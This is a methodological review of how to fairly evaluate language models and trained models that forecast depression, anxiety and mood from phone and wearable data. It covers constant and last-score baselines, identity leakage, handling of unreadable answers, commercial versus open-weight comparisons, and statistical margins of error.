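Rules that always predict the most common class, the mean or the median give everyone the same answer. A model can beat them just by identifying the people who always score high. The last-score rule already uses that information, so a model must do more to beat it, such as detecting that a person is getting worse.

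Even a model that beats both the mean and the last score may be making no use of the sensors. Suppose weekly scores have variance σ² and successive scores have a correlation of r. The average squared errors are then:

- σ² for always predicting the mean
- 2σ²(1 − r) for repeating the last score
- σ²(1 − r²) for a blend of the two, mean + r × (last score − mean)

With r = 0.6, these come to σ², 0.8σ² and 0.64σ². The blend beats the other two rules without using any phone or wearable data. A baseline that learns how much weight to give the questionnaire history, and uses no other data, guards against this mistake.

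Conventional models should receive everything the language model receives, including earlier answers. Ji and colleagues do this but do not report a rule that uses only the first score.

### How much a person's own history explains

DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, reviewed studies that used sensors to predict people's wellbeing over time. About 77% of them made no comparison with each person's usual state. In two public datasets, DeMasi and colleagues found that location-based models seemed to work mainly by predicting each person's average. For some mood measures, guessing that average explained over 80% of the variance.

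"Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning" proposes a measure called user lift, which is the error of guessing a person's usual state minus the model's error for the same person. The usual state should be calculated only from answers given before the test period. If the guess is off by 0.60 points on average and the model by 0.55, the lift is 0.05. The evaluator calculates the lift for every participant and then tests whether the average is above zero. One way to test this is to flip the sign of each person's lift at random, thousands of times, and count how often the average is at least as high as the real one. This treats people, rather than weekly records, as the independent units.

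*Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood* used two baselines without phone data: the person's mean mood and a regression on their mood ratings from the previous two days. It included the regression because averages adapt slowly when someone's mood shifts.

Repeating the last score is likely to be a strong baseline for a weekly PHQ-4, because successive answers cover periods that overlap by a week. In *From Detection to Forecasting*, Gala, Sprigler and colleagues tested a similar method on 121 students from the College Experience dataset. Their simplest method searches a student's record for earlier occurrences of their most recent run of severity classes, then predicts the class that usually followed. If the run has never occurred, it repeats the last class. The method uses no sensor data or answers from other students, and it was right 70.8% of the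 time on average. About 63% of all answers were in the normal class.

Their best model, XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees), reached 77.7% on students who were not in its training data. It received the previous four PHQ-4 answers and five scores summarising the student's behaviour. The extra seven points may come from the behaviour scores or from the roughly 20,000 training examples from other students, which the simple method did not have. Running XGBoost on the questionnaire answers alone would separate the two. In another experiment, Gala and colleagues forecast the next week's behaviour, then predicted the severity class from that forecast alone, with an accuracy of about 66% to 69%.

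Accuracy varied between students, from 41% to 100% for the simplest method. That method was less accurate for students whose PHQ-4 scores fluctuated more (correlation −0.89). It therefore works best for people whose state hardly changes, who least need monitoring.

### Zero-shot agents against the mean

The BALMS benchmark is a large test of language models against a rule that always predicts the same score. Wu and colleagues asked the models for three scores: daily mood from 1 to 5 in DiversityOne, daily stress from 1 to 5 in PMData, and anxiety in GLOBEM, which they describe as ranging from 0 to 3. The models received seven days of data for mood and 14 days for stress and anxiety, and had to return a whole number without any training on the task.

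Wu and colleagues ran each of five backbones in four systems: the plain prompt from *Health-LLM*, the retrieval agent, the code-writing agent PHIA, and a tree-based version of retrieval that can also return parts of days and written daily summaries. They ran each combination with and without an instruction to reason step by step, which makes 40 configurations per dataset. The baseline always predicts the average score in the training data.

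Each cell below gives the mean absolute error without and then with step-by-step reasoning. Bold marks errors lower than the baseline's.

| Dataset and backbone | Plain prompt | Retrieval | Tree retrieval | Code (PHIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiversityOne, mean rule 0.58 | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 1.15 / 1.29 | 1.22 / 1.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.06 / 1.58 | 1.52 / 1.67 | 1.61 / 2.15 | 0.84 / 0.91 |
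| Qwen2.5-14B | **0.44** / 0.79 | **0.53** / 0.84 | 1.16 / 1.68 | 2.11 / 3.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | **0.49** / **0.46** | **0.48** / **0.41** | 1.10 / 1.07 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | **0.42** / **0.41** | 0.87 / **0.51** | 0.98 / 0.73 | 1.11 / 0.82 |
| PMData, mean rule 0.48 | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.78 / 0.64 | 0.64 / 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 / 1.07 | 0.61 / 2.08 | 0.83 / 2.12 | 0.63 / 1.57 |
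| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.62 / 0.52 | 0.71 / **0.47** | 0.76 / 0.48 | 0.57 / 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.50 / **0.46** |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.48 | 0.67 / 0.56 | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.54 / **0.45** |
| GLOBEM, mean rule 0.80 | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.17 / 1.30 | 1.20 / 1.37 | 1.21 / 1.22 | 1.48 / 1.54 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.83 / 2.00 | 1.28 / 2.58 | 1.21 / 1.96 | 1.29 / 2.40 |
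| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.86 / 1.02 | 0.90 / 1.19 | 0.93 / 1.05 | 1.52 / 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 1.23 / 1.17 | 1.11 / 1.05 | 1.21 / 1.21 | 1.68 / 1.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 1.41 / 1.27 |

Going by the bold entries, 9 of the 40 configurations beat the mean baseline on DiversityOne, 3 beat it on PMData (where another 3 tied with it) and none beat it on GLOBEM. The three on PMData beat it by 0.01 to 0.03 points on data from 16 people. With 40 configurations tried, a few differences that small could easily be due to chance. The PMData prompt also includes the person's own mood rating, so a rule that predicts stress from mood alone would be a fairer comparison than the mean.

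All five backbones date from 2025 or earlier, and four are small open-weight models, so these counts may understate what current models can do. The effect of step-by-step reasoning depended heavily on the backbone. It lowered error in 23 of the 24 comparisons using DeepSeek and Claude and left it unchanged in the other, but it raised Mistral's error in all 12. For the two Qwen models, it lowered error in every system on PMData and raised it in every system on the other datasets.

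The code-writing agent's results show why the comparison should include a rule that always gives the same answer. With Qwen2.5-14B, the agent answered 3 for 77% of the PMData windows, and its error was fairly low (0.57) largely because 3 is close to the average. On GLOBEM it answered 2 for 86% of windows, although most anxiety scores were low, and its error was almost twice that of always predicting the mean. On DiversityOne it almost never produced a usable answer.

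Wu and colleagues traced the repeated answers to faults in the code. Some programs printed nothing, and others used variables that no longer existed. Many relied on arbitrary thresholds, such as 20,000 steps, that put nearly everyone on the same side.

The mean rule has one advantage over a zero-shot model, which is that it uses labelled data. The model's prompt includes the ends of the scale but not the typical score. An evaluator could add the training average to the prompt and run the test again. If the error falls to about the level of the mean rule, the model was mostly missing the typical score, and the sensor data still add little.

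### Why the median is the stronger constant

When a model predicts the same score for everyone, the mean gives the lowest squared error and the median gives the lowest absolute error. Raising the prediction by 0.1 brings it closer to everyone who scored above it and moves it away from everyone else. This lowers the absolute error as long as more than half of the people scored above the prediction, which stops being true at the median.

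The difference matters when scores are lopsided, as depression and anxiety scores usually are. In the earlier invented group of 100 people, 60 score 0 on the PHQ-2, 20 score 1, 10 score 2 and 10 score 5. Always predicting the mean, 0.9, gives an error of 1.08, while always predicting the median, 0, gives an error of 0.90. A model with an error of 1.00 would therefore do better than predicting the mean but worse than predicting the median.

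This could even affect the nine wins on DiversityOne. Suppose 70% of mood ratings were 4, 19% were 3 and 11% were 2. Always predicting the mean, 3.59, would give an error of 0.57, close to the published 0.58. Always predicting the median, 4, would give 0.41, which equals the best result in the table. The real ratings may be less lopsided, but until someone calculates the error from always predicting their median, the wins are weak evidence that the models learned anything from the phone data.

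A model with a larger absolute error than always predicting the median may still be useful, since it may put more people on the correct side of the cut-off, as one did in that example. An evaluator should therefore compare the model with constant rules on recall or macro-F1 as well as on absolute error.

### Longer histories and fewer sensors

With Qwen2.5-14B, more days of data worsened performance with the plain prompt but improved it with retrieval. The code-writing agent's performance stayed stable on PMData because the length of the record does not affect its prompt, but the agent was slow and its performance remained poor on GLOBEM.

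Retrieval reduced the model's errors, but not enough to make the model clearly useful. With 14 days of data and no step-by-step reasoning, the errors were 0.71 on PMData and 0.90 on GLOBEM. Even if retrieval reduced these by the full 29% and 9%, they would be about 0.50 and 0.82, still slightly worse than predicting the mean.

Removing the phone data often reduced the error on GLOBEM. Wu and colleagues retested four of the backbones with only the Fitbit data, and the error fell in 20 of 32 comparisons, stayed the same in 7 and rose in 5. The code-writing agent improved every time. Qwen2.5-14B with the plain prompt reached an error of 0.80, the same as the mean rule. However, the code-writing agent's errors with DeepSeek and all sensors are 1.14 and 1.07 in this comparison but 1.68 and 1.29 in the main results, so its gain with DeepSeek is uncertain.

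These results show that the tested systems made poor use of the phone data, which might still contain useful information. Training a conventional model once on the Fitbit features and once on all the features would help to show whether the phone data has only a weak signal or the tested systems cannot extract it.

### Forecasting severity in College Experience

Feng and colleagues compared language models with trained models at forecasting a student's severity class a week ahead. The language models were GPT-4.1 and three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, and the trained models were six conventional models and four neural networks.

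The table shows the best version of each, and the last column gives the score without information about which student a sample came from.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 without student identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "normal" | 0.552 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Decision tree | 0.570 | 0.274 | 0.159 |
| Random forest | 0.619 | 0.405 | 0.227 |
| XGBoost | 0.640 | 0.444 | 0.269 |
| LightGBM | 0.644 | 0.453 | 0.304 |
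| Support vector machine | 0.657 | 0.491 | 0.267 |
| Logistic regression | 0.615 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.643 | 0.515 | 0.225 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.666 | 0.544 | 0.180 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.652 | 0.546 | 0.256 |
| Transformer | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.287 |
| Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, few-shot | 0.595–0.597 | 0.441–0.442 | Not applicable |

The best neural network was a Transformer trained on the sensor data, with a macro-F1 of 0.58. The language models reached 0.44, behind every neural network and four of the six conventional models. Their accuracy was only four to five points higher than that of always answering "normal".

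Tuning made a large difference to the trained models. Feng and colleagues tried several loss functions, which define the error that training reduces. The Transformer scored 0.50 with the standard loss function and 0.58 with one that concentrates on hard cases. The language models would have looked more competitive if the study had used only the standard one. The trained models were also at a disadvantage because they learned from two-week windows but received only one week of data in the test.

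Without examples, the language models hardly did the task. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B labeled every test sample "normal", so they scored the same as the constant rule. Qwen3-8B chose "moderate" for most samples and was right 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 chose "mild" for nearly all samples. The paper reports an accuracy of zero for GPT-4.1, but the model's recall figures imply about 31%.

Feng and colleagues found that adding past windows with their correct classes helped the models most. Giving them average feature values for each class, or a description by GPT-4.1 of how the classes differ, worked less well. Fine-tuning Qwen3 with LoRA gave a macro-F1 of 0.19 to 0.38. The language models did best when the input was reduced to weekly averages of five broad behaviour scores, so a one-week test window contained only five numbers.

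### Whether the models copied the example

The four language models behaved very differently without examples, but their best few-shot scores differ by less than 0.001. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a plateau that larger models do not overcome. The models may instead have mostly repeated the class of the example in the prompt. This is an inference from the published figures, which do not include the examples.

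The mix of predicted classes fits it. Precision and recall make it possible to work out how often GPT-4.1 chose each class when the prompt contained the most recent example:

| Class | Samples before the test period | Test samples | GPT-4.1's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64% | 55% | 66% |
| Mild | 25% | 32% | 23% |
| Moderate | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| Severe | 4% | 5% | 4% |

Students reported more symptoms in the test period than before it, but the predictions follow the earlier mix of normal and symptomatic reports. Copying from the examples would produce this pattern if they came from the earlier period. A model that leaned towards "normal" might produce something similar, so the match does not prove that the model copied.

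In other tasks, language models do copy from the examples in their prompts. *Z-ICL* (2022) included the test text among the examples and found that models repeated its attached label in most cases. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found more blind copying in models trained with similar examples in the prompt than in models trained with a contrasting selection.

A last-score rule would test the explanation directly. For each test window, the evaluator returns the class of the example that the language model received, then scores these answers in the usual way. If this rule also reaches about 0.44, the model does no better than repeating the example's class.

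The evaluator can also measure how often the two answers agree. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026), a study of models that classify images, calls this the copy rate and measures it for the last example in the prompt. A high rate is ambiguous here because many students stay in the same class, so a model that read the sensor data correctly would also often agree with the example. The study also shuffles the labels of the examples. In the student data, an evaluator could change only the example's label, from "normal" to "severe". If the prediction also changes to "severe", the model is following the label.

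### What student identity contributes

Every student appears in both the training and test data, so the trained models could benefit from identity leakage. Feng and colleagues measured how much identity matters by running each model with and without a student identifier. The conventional models received it as an extra input, and the neural networks learned a set of numbers to represent each student.

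Adding the student identifier raised macro-F1 by 0.36 for the multilayer perceptron, the simplest of the four neural networks, and by about 0.29 for the others. Without it, the perceptron scored 0.180, about what always answering "normal" would score. The effect was greatest for severe cases. The perceptron found none of the 238 without the identifier and 117 with it, while raising only ten false alarms. It probably learned which students usually report severe symptoms. The Transformer had exactly the same precision and recall for severe cases as the perceptron, which would make sense if both networks were flagging the same students.

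A service for existing users can legitimately use this knowledge, but a rule that repeats each person's last score also captures much of it. The comparison needs to include that rule and a separate count of severe weeks that followed a milder answer. In Gala and colleagues' study, a plain linear regression using four past answers and behaviour scores had an average F1 of about 0.60 over the same four classes, on students who were not in its training data. The two studies selected students differently, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that recent answers can provide much of the predictive value of an identifier.

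Without identifiers, the trained models fall to between 0.16 and 0.30, below the few-shot language models. But the language models are given a recent example containing the student's own earlier class, which the trained models then lack, so the gap doesn't show that language models are better at interpreting phone data. The evaluator could make the comparison fair by giving LightGBM that class as another input.

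In another experiment, Feng and colleagues extended the test window from seven days towards the full fortnight. Logistic regression and the support vector machine gradually became more accurate, but the neural networks and language models did best with only the first week. The PHQ-4 covers the whole fortnight, so the extra days should help, and a model that gains nothing from them may again be relying on the identifier or the example instead of the sensor data. Feng and colleagues interpret the result differently, as a sign that these models can predict early.

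### When labels are scarce

The case for language models is strongest when a new service has sensor data but few questionnaire answers, because a conventional model cannot learn much from ten people.

Fan and colleagues tested models on groups of GLOBEM students who were not in the training data. GPT-5.0, prompted without examples, had an average anxiety error of 1.37 on the scale from 0 to 6. Linear regression, trained on between 2,000 and 2,700 labelled windows, had an error of 1.35. Nearly matching it without labels is an advantage. However, GPT-5.0 did much worse than linear regression on depression, with an error of 1.68 against 1.34, and on both anxiety and depression in College Experience.

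Fine-tuning a small Qwen3 model reduced the GLOBEM errors to 1.24 and 1.22, slightly below the best conventional results of 1.28 and 1.26, but this required labels. The labels could come from another study. After fine-tuning only on College Experience, the model had errors on GLOBEM of 1.29 for anxiety and 1.43 for depression, which is better than linear regression trained on GLOBEM itself for anxiety but worse for depression. Fan and colleagues' tables include no simple rule that always predicts the same score or repeats a person's last score, so it is unclear how much any of these models gained from the sensor data.

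Simple rules remain strong when labels are scarce. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the average of 25 people's scores has a typical error of only 0.2 points. A team with enough labels to measure its model's error also has enough to set some aside and calculate a median. The invented results below show why this matters:

| People with labels | Language model | Median | Regression |
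|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.60 |
| 50 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| 500 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The language model never has the lowest error, even though it needs the fewest labels. The median is more accurate than the language model with five people, and regression is best once there are 500. A paper that compared the language model only with regression, using five people, would still report a large advantage for the language model.

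A fair test would produce a table like this from real data. At each sample size, every method gets labelled data from the same people, whether it uses the data as examples in a prompt, for training or to calculate a median. The evaluator repeats the test with many different samples, since five unusual people could decide the result, and always tests on the same group of new people. If the language model receives a person's earlier answers, the other methods must receive them too.

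A researcher who tries 20 prompts on 200 labelled windows and keeps the best one has used 200 labels, even if the final prompt contains no examples. The conventional model should get the same 200 windows, with its settings chosen by cross-validation within them. For a small sample, those settings should include a model so simplified that it can simply predict the average, because an untuned regression with 59 features and 20 people will fail for reasons that have little to do with the value of language models.

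## Comparing commercial and open-weight models fairly

A team building a sensing app can send its data to a commercial model or run an open-weight one itself. It wants to know which gives better estimates, and whether the difference justifies sharing people's records with another company. Published comparisons seldom answer these questions because they vary more than the model. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B estimated anxiety in the GLOBEM dataset better than GPT-5.0, but it had been trained on more than 2,000 labelled windows, while GPT-5.0 had been given none. When both received the same plain prompt, GPT-5.0's error was much lower, at 1.37 points against 2.22 for Qwen3-4B.

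### What to hold equal and what to report

| Item | Hold equal | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | People, days and features | Anything a method could not use, and the number of cases each model answered |
| Prompt effort | Number of prompts tried, on the same development data | How many versions the team tried, and the final wording |
| Added pipeline | Summaries, retrieval, code tools | Each model's score with and without the pipeline |
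| Solved examples | Number, and the rule for choosing them | Whether they come from the person under test |
| Model version | One fixed version throughout | Full dated name or file, any compression, and the test dates |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how much chance affects the wording) and number of runs | Both, plus the spread between runs |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | Number of retries and the scoring rule | A count of each for every model |

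Evaluators can put equal effort into prompting each model by using the same prompts for all of them or by trying the same number of prompts with each. Wu and colleagues took the first approach, giving Claude Haiku 4.5, their only commercial model, the same prompts and settings as the open-weight models. This makes a test easy to repeat, but the wording may happen to suit one model. In the second approach, an evaluator might try ten prompts with every model and then test each model with its best one. This takes more runs but is closer to what a developer would do.

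Small choices matter when models are close. Feng and colleagues report these macro-F1 scores for prompts with solved examples, using daily values of all 35 features:

| Model | Most recent example | Most similar example |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.391 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.436 | 0.442 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.433 | 0.439 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.440 | 0.422 |

GPT-4.1 ranks first with the most recent example and third with the most similar one. The top models' scores are so close that neither ranking is a good reason to choose a model.

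Some options exist for only one kind of model. Feng and colleagues could fine-tune Qwen3 but not GPT-4.1, whose parameters OpenAI does not release. They also gave Qwen3 a description of the severity classes, which GPT-4.1 had written from students' records. This tested a combination of the two models, which no longer keeps all the data on local computers.

Fine-tuning can also reverse the order of the models. Fan and colleagues applied the same training method to four open-weight models and measured the error on GLOBEM:

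| Model | Anxiety, before → after | Depression, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.22 → 1.24 | 2.88 → 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.83 → 1.33 | 3.31 → 1.27 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 2.54 → 1.49 | 2.47 → 1.35 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 3.10 → 1.91 | 3.24 → 1.31 |

On depression, GPT-oss-20B had the lowest error before fine-tuning and the highest after it. A zero-shot ranking is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model to fine-tune.

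Models can be scored on different test cases without a reader noticing. On one of Fan and colleagues' GLOBEM subsets, which has 1,448 windows, GPT-5.0's average anxiety error is 1.30. Its standard error (the typical gap between a measured average and the true one) is 0.08, while the other methods' is 0.03. Errors that lie between 0 and 6 and average 1.30 cannot have a standard deviation above 2.5, so the standard error across all 1,448 windows could be at most 2.5/√1448, or about 0.066. GPT-5.0 therefore probably answered for fewer windows, perhaps about 200 if its errors vary as much as those of linear regression. Testing an expensive model on a sample is reasonable, but the other methods' scores should then come from the same sample.

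Zheng and colleagues give dated names for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each of which identifies a single version. For GPT-3.5 they give only "gpt-3.5-turbo", a name OpenAI has used for successive versions, so readers can't tell from it which version produced the scores.

### Answers that software cannot read

A program has to extract a class or a number from each reply, and it fails if the model refuses, runs out of space before answering, or gives two different scores. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, the code-writing agent with Qwen2.5-14B gave no readable answer for 757 of 761 DiversityOne windows, yet its reported error is 2.11. That error can't come from the four readable answers alone, because the average of four whole-number errors is always a multiple of 0.25. The calculation most likely substituted other values for the missing answers. If so, the 2.11 reflects those values more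 than the agent's performance.

How evaluators handle unreadable answers can decide which model scores highest. In an invented test of 200 windows, model A gives 200 readable answers, of which 150 are right, model B gives 120, of which 96 are right, and model C gives 190, of which 145 are right. The most common class is the correct label for 60% of the windows without a readable answer.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
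|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score readable answers only | 75.0% | 80.0% | 76.3% | B |
| Count unreadable answers as wrong | 75.0% | 48.0% | 72.5% | A |
| Replace them with the most common class | 75.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% | C |
| Drop models with over 10% unreadable, then score readable answers | 75.0% | – | 76.3% | C |

For a service that must give everyone an answer, the most useful main result is a score that counts unreadable answers as wrong. Scoring only the readable answers rewards a model for skipping hard cases, and replacing the unreadable ones gives it credit for guesses it never made. Dropping a model from the comparison hides the failure and may exclude one that would do well after a small change to the prompt.

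Zheng and colleagues dropped two open-weight mental health models, Mental-Alpaca and MentalLlama, because of "inadequate outputs". Their results therefore compare ProMind-LLM with general models but not with any other team's specialist model. They could have kept both models, counted unreadable answers as wrong, and reported how many there were. Readers could then have seen whether the models misjudged people or only failed to follow the answer format.

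Evaluators should count refusals separately because they may not be random. A developer may have trained a commercial model to avoid judging anyone's mental health, especially when the record looks alarming. If 20 people are at risk and the model refuses to assess 8 of them but flags 10 of the other 12, its recall is 83% on the cases it answered and 50% on all 20.

An evaluator can restrict an open-weight model's replies to the digits 0 to 6, and some commercial services have a similar setting. An evaluator who restricts one model's replies should do the same for every model that allows it. Training can also teach a model to answer in the required format. Fan and colleagues gave unreadable answers a reward of zero, so their fine-tuned models learned the format along with the task. Comparing the share of unreadable answers before and after training would help separate the effect of learning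 the format from that of learning the task.

### Privacy, cost and reproducibility

Running an open-weight model locally keeps the records under the research team's control, which is why Zheng and colleagues built ProMind-LLM from small models. Local use also avoids most of the difficulty with GLOBEM's access terms. But privacy still depends on the computer's security, and a small team may protect its server less well than a large provider does.

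Commercial services charge by use, while a local server costs about the same whether or not anyone uses it. If a server cost $1,500 a month and each commercial prediction cost 2 cents (both invented prices), the two options would cost the same at 75,000 predictions a month. Checking 10,000 people weekly takes about 43,000 predictions a month, so the commercial model would be cheaper. If each prediction took six calls instead of one, the break-even point would fall to 12,500 predictions, and the server would be cheaper as long as it could handle the load. Evaluators should therefore report the number of calls and the amount of text per prediction as well as accuracy.

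Open-weight models are easier to retest later because a team can archive the exact model file, though compression and different serving software can still change some answers. A commercial provider may withdraw a version, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Saving every prompt and raw reply at least lets others rescore the results, if the data agreement permits sharing them.

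### How Ji and colleagues tested OAK-Mind

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues published OAK-Mind, a system that predicts the direction of change in a person's depression or anxiety score. Four of its six agents each cover one type of data (sleep, physical activity, mobility or phone use), a fifth combines their reports, and a sixth rates symptoms. All six are prompts to the same model, which was GPT-5.4 in the main test.

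The prompts also contain domain knowledge. Ji and colleagues collected 73,225 publications, had GPT-5 mini screen them, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract about three million relationships between behaviours, conditions and other entities. Each behaviour agent receives only a sentence or two of this knowledge. For anxiety, for example, the mobility agent's prompt includes a note that more time at home and less variety in places may go with higher anxiety. Some of the publications may analyse GLOBEM or College Experience, so the prompts could include findings from these test datasets even though they include no other participant's labels.

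The comparison includes five supervised methods, four zero-shot prompts adapted from earlier studies, and a rule that always answers "stable". The supervised methods range from logistic regression to collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's label from people who behave similarly. All the zero-shot prompts also use GPT-5.4, so their gap to OAK-Mind comes from the prompts and pipeline and not from the model. Every language-model result is the mean of five runs at a temperature of 1.2. The cells give accuracy and then macro-F1, with the best value from each group of methods:

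| Task | Always "stable" | Zero-shot prompts | Supervised | OAK-Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, GLOBEM | 0.45 / 0.21 | 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.56 / 0.46 |
| Depression, College Experience | 0.40 / 0.19 | 0.41 / 0.40 | 0.48 / 0.44 | 0.52 / 0.51 |
| Anxiety, GLOBEM | 0.42 / 0.20 | 0.38 / 0.35 | 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.42 |
| Anxiety, College Experience | 0.35 / 0.19 | 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0.48 / 0.47 |

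OAK-Mind scores highest or ties for highest throughout. It leads most clearly in accuracy on GLOBEM depression, but its macro-F1 there is only 0.02 above the best supervised method's.

The supervised methods were trained on few examples. To keep a 70/30 ratio between training and test pairs, Ji and colleagues sampled 290 of the eligible training pairs for GLOBEM and 93 for College Experience. Three of the five methods turned each of GLOBEM's 59 features into six statistics for each window, which gave 708 inputs per example, with only 290 examples to train on. The test fairly represents a study with few labels, but the supervised methods might have done better with all the eligible pairs or with fewer inputs.

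To see whether the pipeline helps other models, Ji and colleagues ran it on GLOBEM with GPT-5.2, Qwen-plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-chat. It beat a plain prompt on every measure with all four. They report the improvements as relative gains, and the largest is a 121.9% rise in macro-F1 for GPT-5.2 on depression. If GPT-5.2 scored 0.21 with the plain prompt, which is what always answering "stable" would score, that rise would bring it to about 0.47, the same as GPT-5.4's score. Relative gains cannot rank the models, because a model that scores poorly with a plain prompt has more room to improve. The test also doesn't compare commercial models with open-weight ones, because Qwen-plus is commercial and "DeepSeek-chat" is the name of a service that its owner can switch to a newer version.

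Ji and colleagues also removed parts of the pipeline. These are the accuracies with GPT-5.4:

| Version | Depression, GLOBEM | Depression, College Experience | Anxiety, GLOBEM | Anxiety, College Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| No domain knowledge | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One agent for all behaviour | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| No symptom rating | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
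| Symptom rating only | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Plain prompt | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Combining behaviour analysis with symptom rating beats either alone in all four columns. The contribution of domain knowledge is much less certain, because a difference of 0.03 amounts to about four people on GLOBEM and one on College Experience. For depression on GLOBEM, macro-F1 was higher without domain knowledge (0.48) than with it (0.46).

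Two details need checking before anyone builds on these results. In three of the four columns, the plain prompt has the same four scores as the rule that always answers "stable". GPT-5.4 may have given that answer for every person in all five runs, or someone may have copied the wrong row. The description of the symptom-rating agent also differs from its printed prompt. In the description, the agent estimates two item scores and adds them up, but in the prompt for GLOBEM depression, it has to give one overall judgement of improved, stable or worsened. The supplementary prompt files and the raw replies could resolve both questions.

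### What the first assessment could explain

None of the ten comparison methods uses the first assessment alone. The supervised methods and zero-shot prompts receive it together with the sensor data, and the "stable" rule ignores it. This is a serious gap because a score of 0 cannot fall and high scores tend to fall, so the first score alone partly predicts the direction of change.

An invented group shows how far this can go. It has 124 people, 56 of them stable, to match GLOBEM depression.

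| First score | Improved | Stable | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36 | 14 |
| 1 or 2 | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| 3 or more | 20 | 4 | 4 |

A rule that predicts "stable" for people at 0 and "improved" for everyone else uses no sensor data and misses every person who got worse. It is right for 74 people, an accuracy of 0.60, and has a balanced accuracy of 0.55 and a macro-F1 of 0.45. On the real data, OAK-Mind has an accuracy of 0.56, a balanced accuracy of 0.57 and a macro-F1 of 0.46.

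The similarity does not prove that OAK-Mind works like this rule, since the group is invented. But OAK-Mind's weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each class by class size, is 0.48, well below its accuracy of 0.56. The two figures would be equal if OAK-Mind predicted each class as often as it occurs, so it must predict some classes too often and others too rarely. Under the printed prompts for GLOBEM depression, the sleep, activity and phone agents must treat partial easing or re-engagement as "meaningful improvement", which could push answers towards "improved". A table of predicted against actual classes would show whether the answers lean that way. To test what the sensors add, an evaluator can fit the best first-score rule on the training pairs, then run OAK-Mind with each person's real first score but another person's sensor data.

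### How much 124 people can show

For an accuracy p measured on n people, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 124 people, the margin of error is about 9 points for both 0.56 and 0.47, so the two intervals overlap widely. With the 40 people in College Experience, the margin is 15 points, and the difference between 0.52 and 0.48 is one or two people. On GLOBEM anxiety, the lead of 0.01 is about one person.

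Overlapping intervals do not settle whether one method is better, because both methods assessed the same people. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends reporting the difference between two models on each question, along with its standard error. If dᵢ is the difference for person i and d̄ is the average difference, then

standard error = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

as given in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026). People whom both methods get right, or both get wrong, contribute little to it.

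For right-or-wrong answers, McNemar's test uses only the people on whom exactly one method is right. On GLOBEM depression, OAK-Mind was right for about 69 people and the best supervised method for about 58, a lead of 11. The p-value, the probability of a lead at least this large in either direction if the two methods were equally good, depends on how that lead came about:

| Only OAK-Mind right | Only the other method right | p-value |
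|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2 | 0.007 |
| 21 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 36 | 25 | 0.20 |

The same two accuracies could therefore be strong or weak evidence. Readers can't tell which from Ji and colleagues' tables, but they could from a file with the predictions for each person.

A bootstrap over people gives an interval for the difference and also works for macro-F1 or average error:

1. Draw 124 people at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw.
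2. For every person drawn, take the results of both methods, including all their runs and all their windows.
3. Calculate the difference between the methods.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

In the middle case of the table, the interval would run from about 0 to 18 points.

Averaging five runs does not solve the problem, because every run assesses the same 124 people. It removes only the chance variation in the model's replies. Let V be the variance between people in how likely the model is to be right about them, and W the average variance between runs for one person. With k runs, the variance of the measured accuracy is

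(V + W/k) / n

If average accuracy is 0.56 and we assume that V is 0.16, W is about 0.086. The margin of error is then 8.7 points with one run and 7.4 with five, and it would still be 7.0 with an unlimited number. An evaluator who treated the results of the five runs as coming from 620 separate people would wrongly report a margin of 3.9 points.

Repeated runs are still useful for checking the method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If an evaluation shows a significant difference between two samples from GPT-5.4, something is wrong with the calculation.

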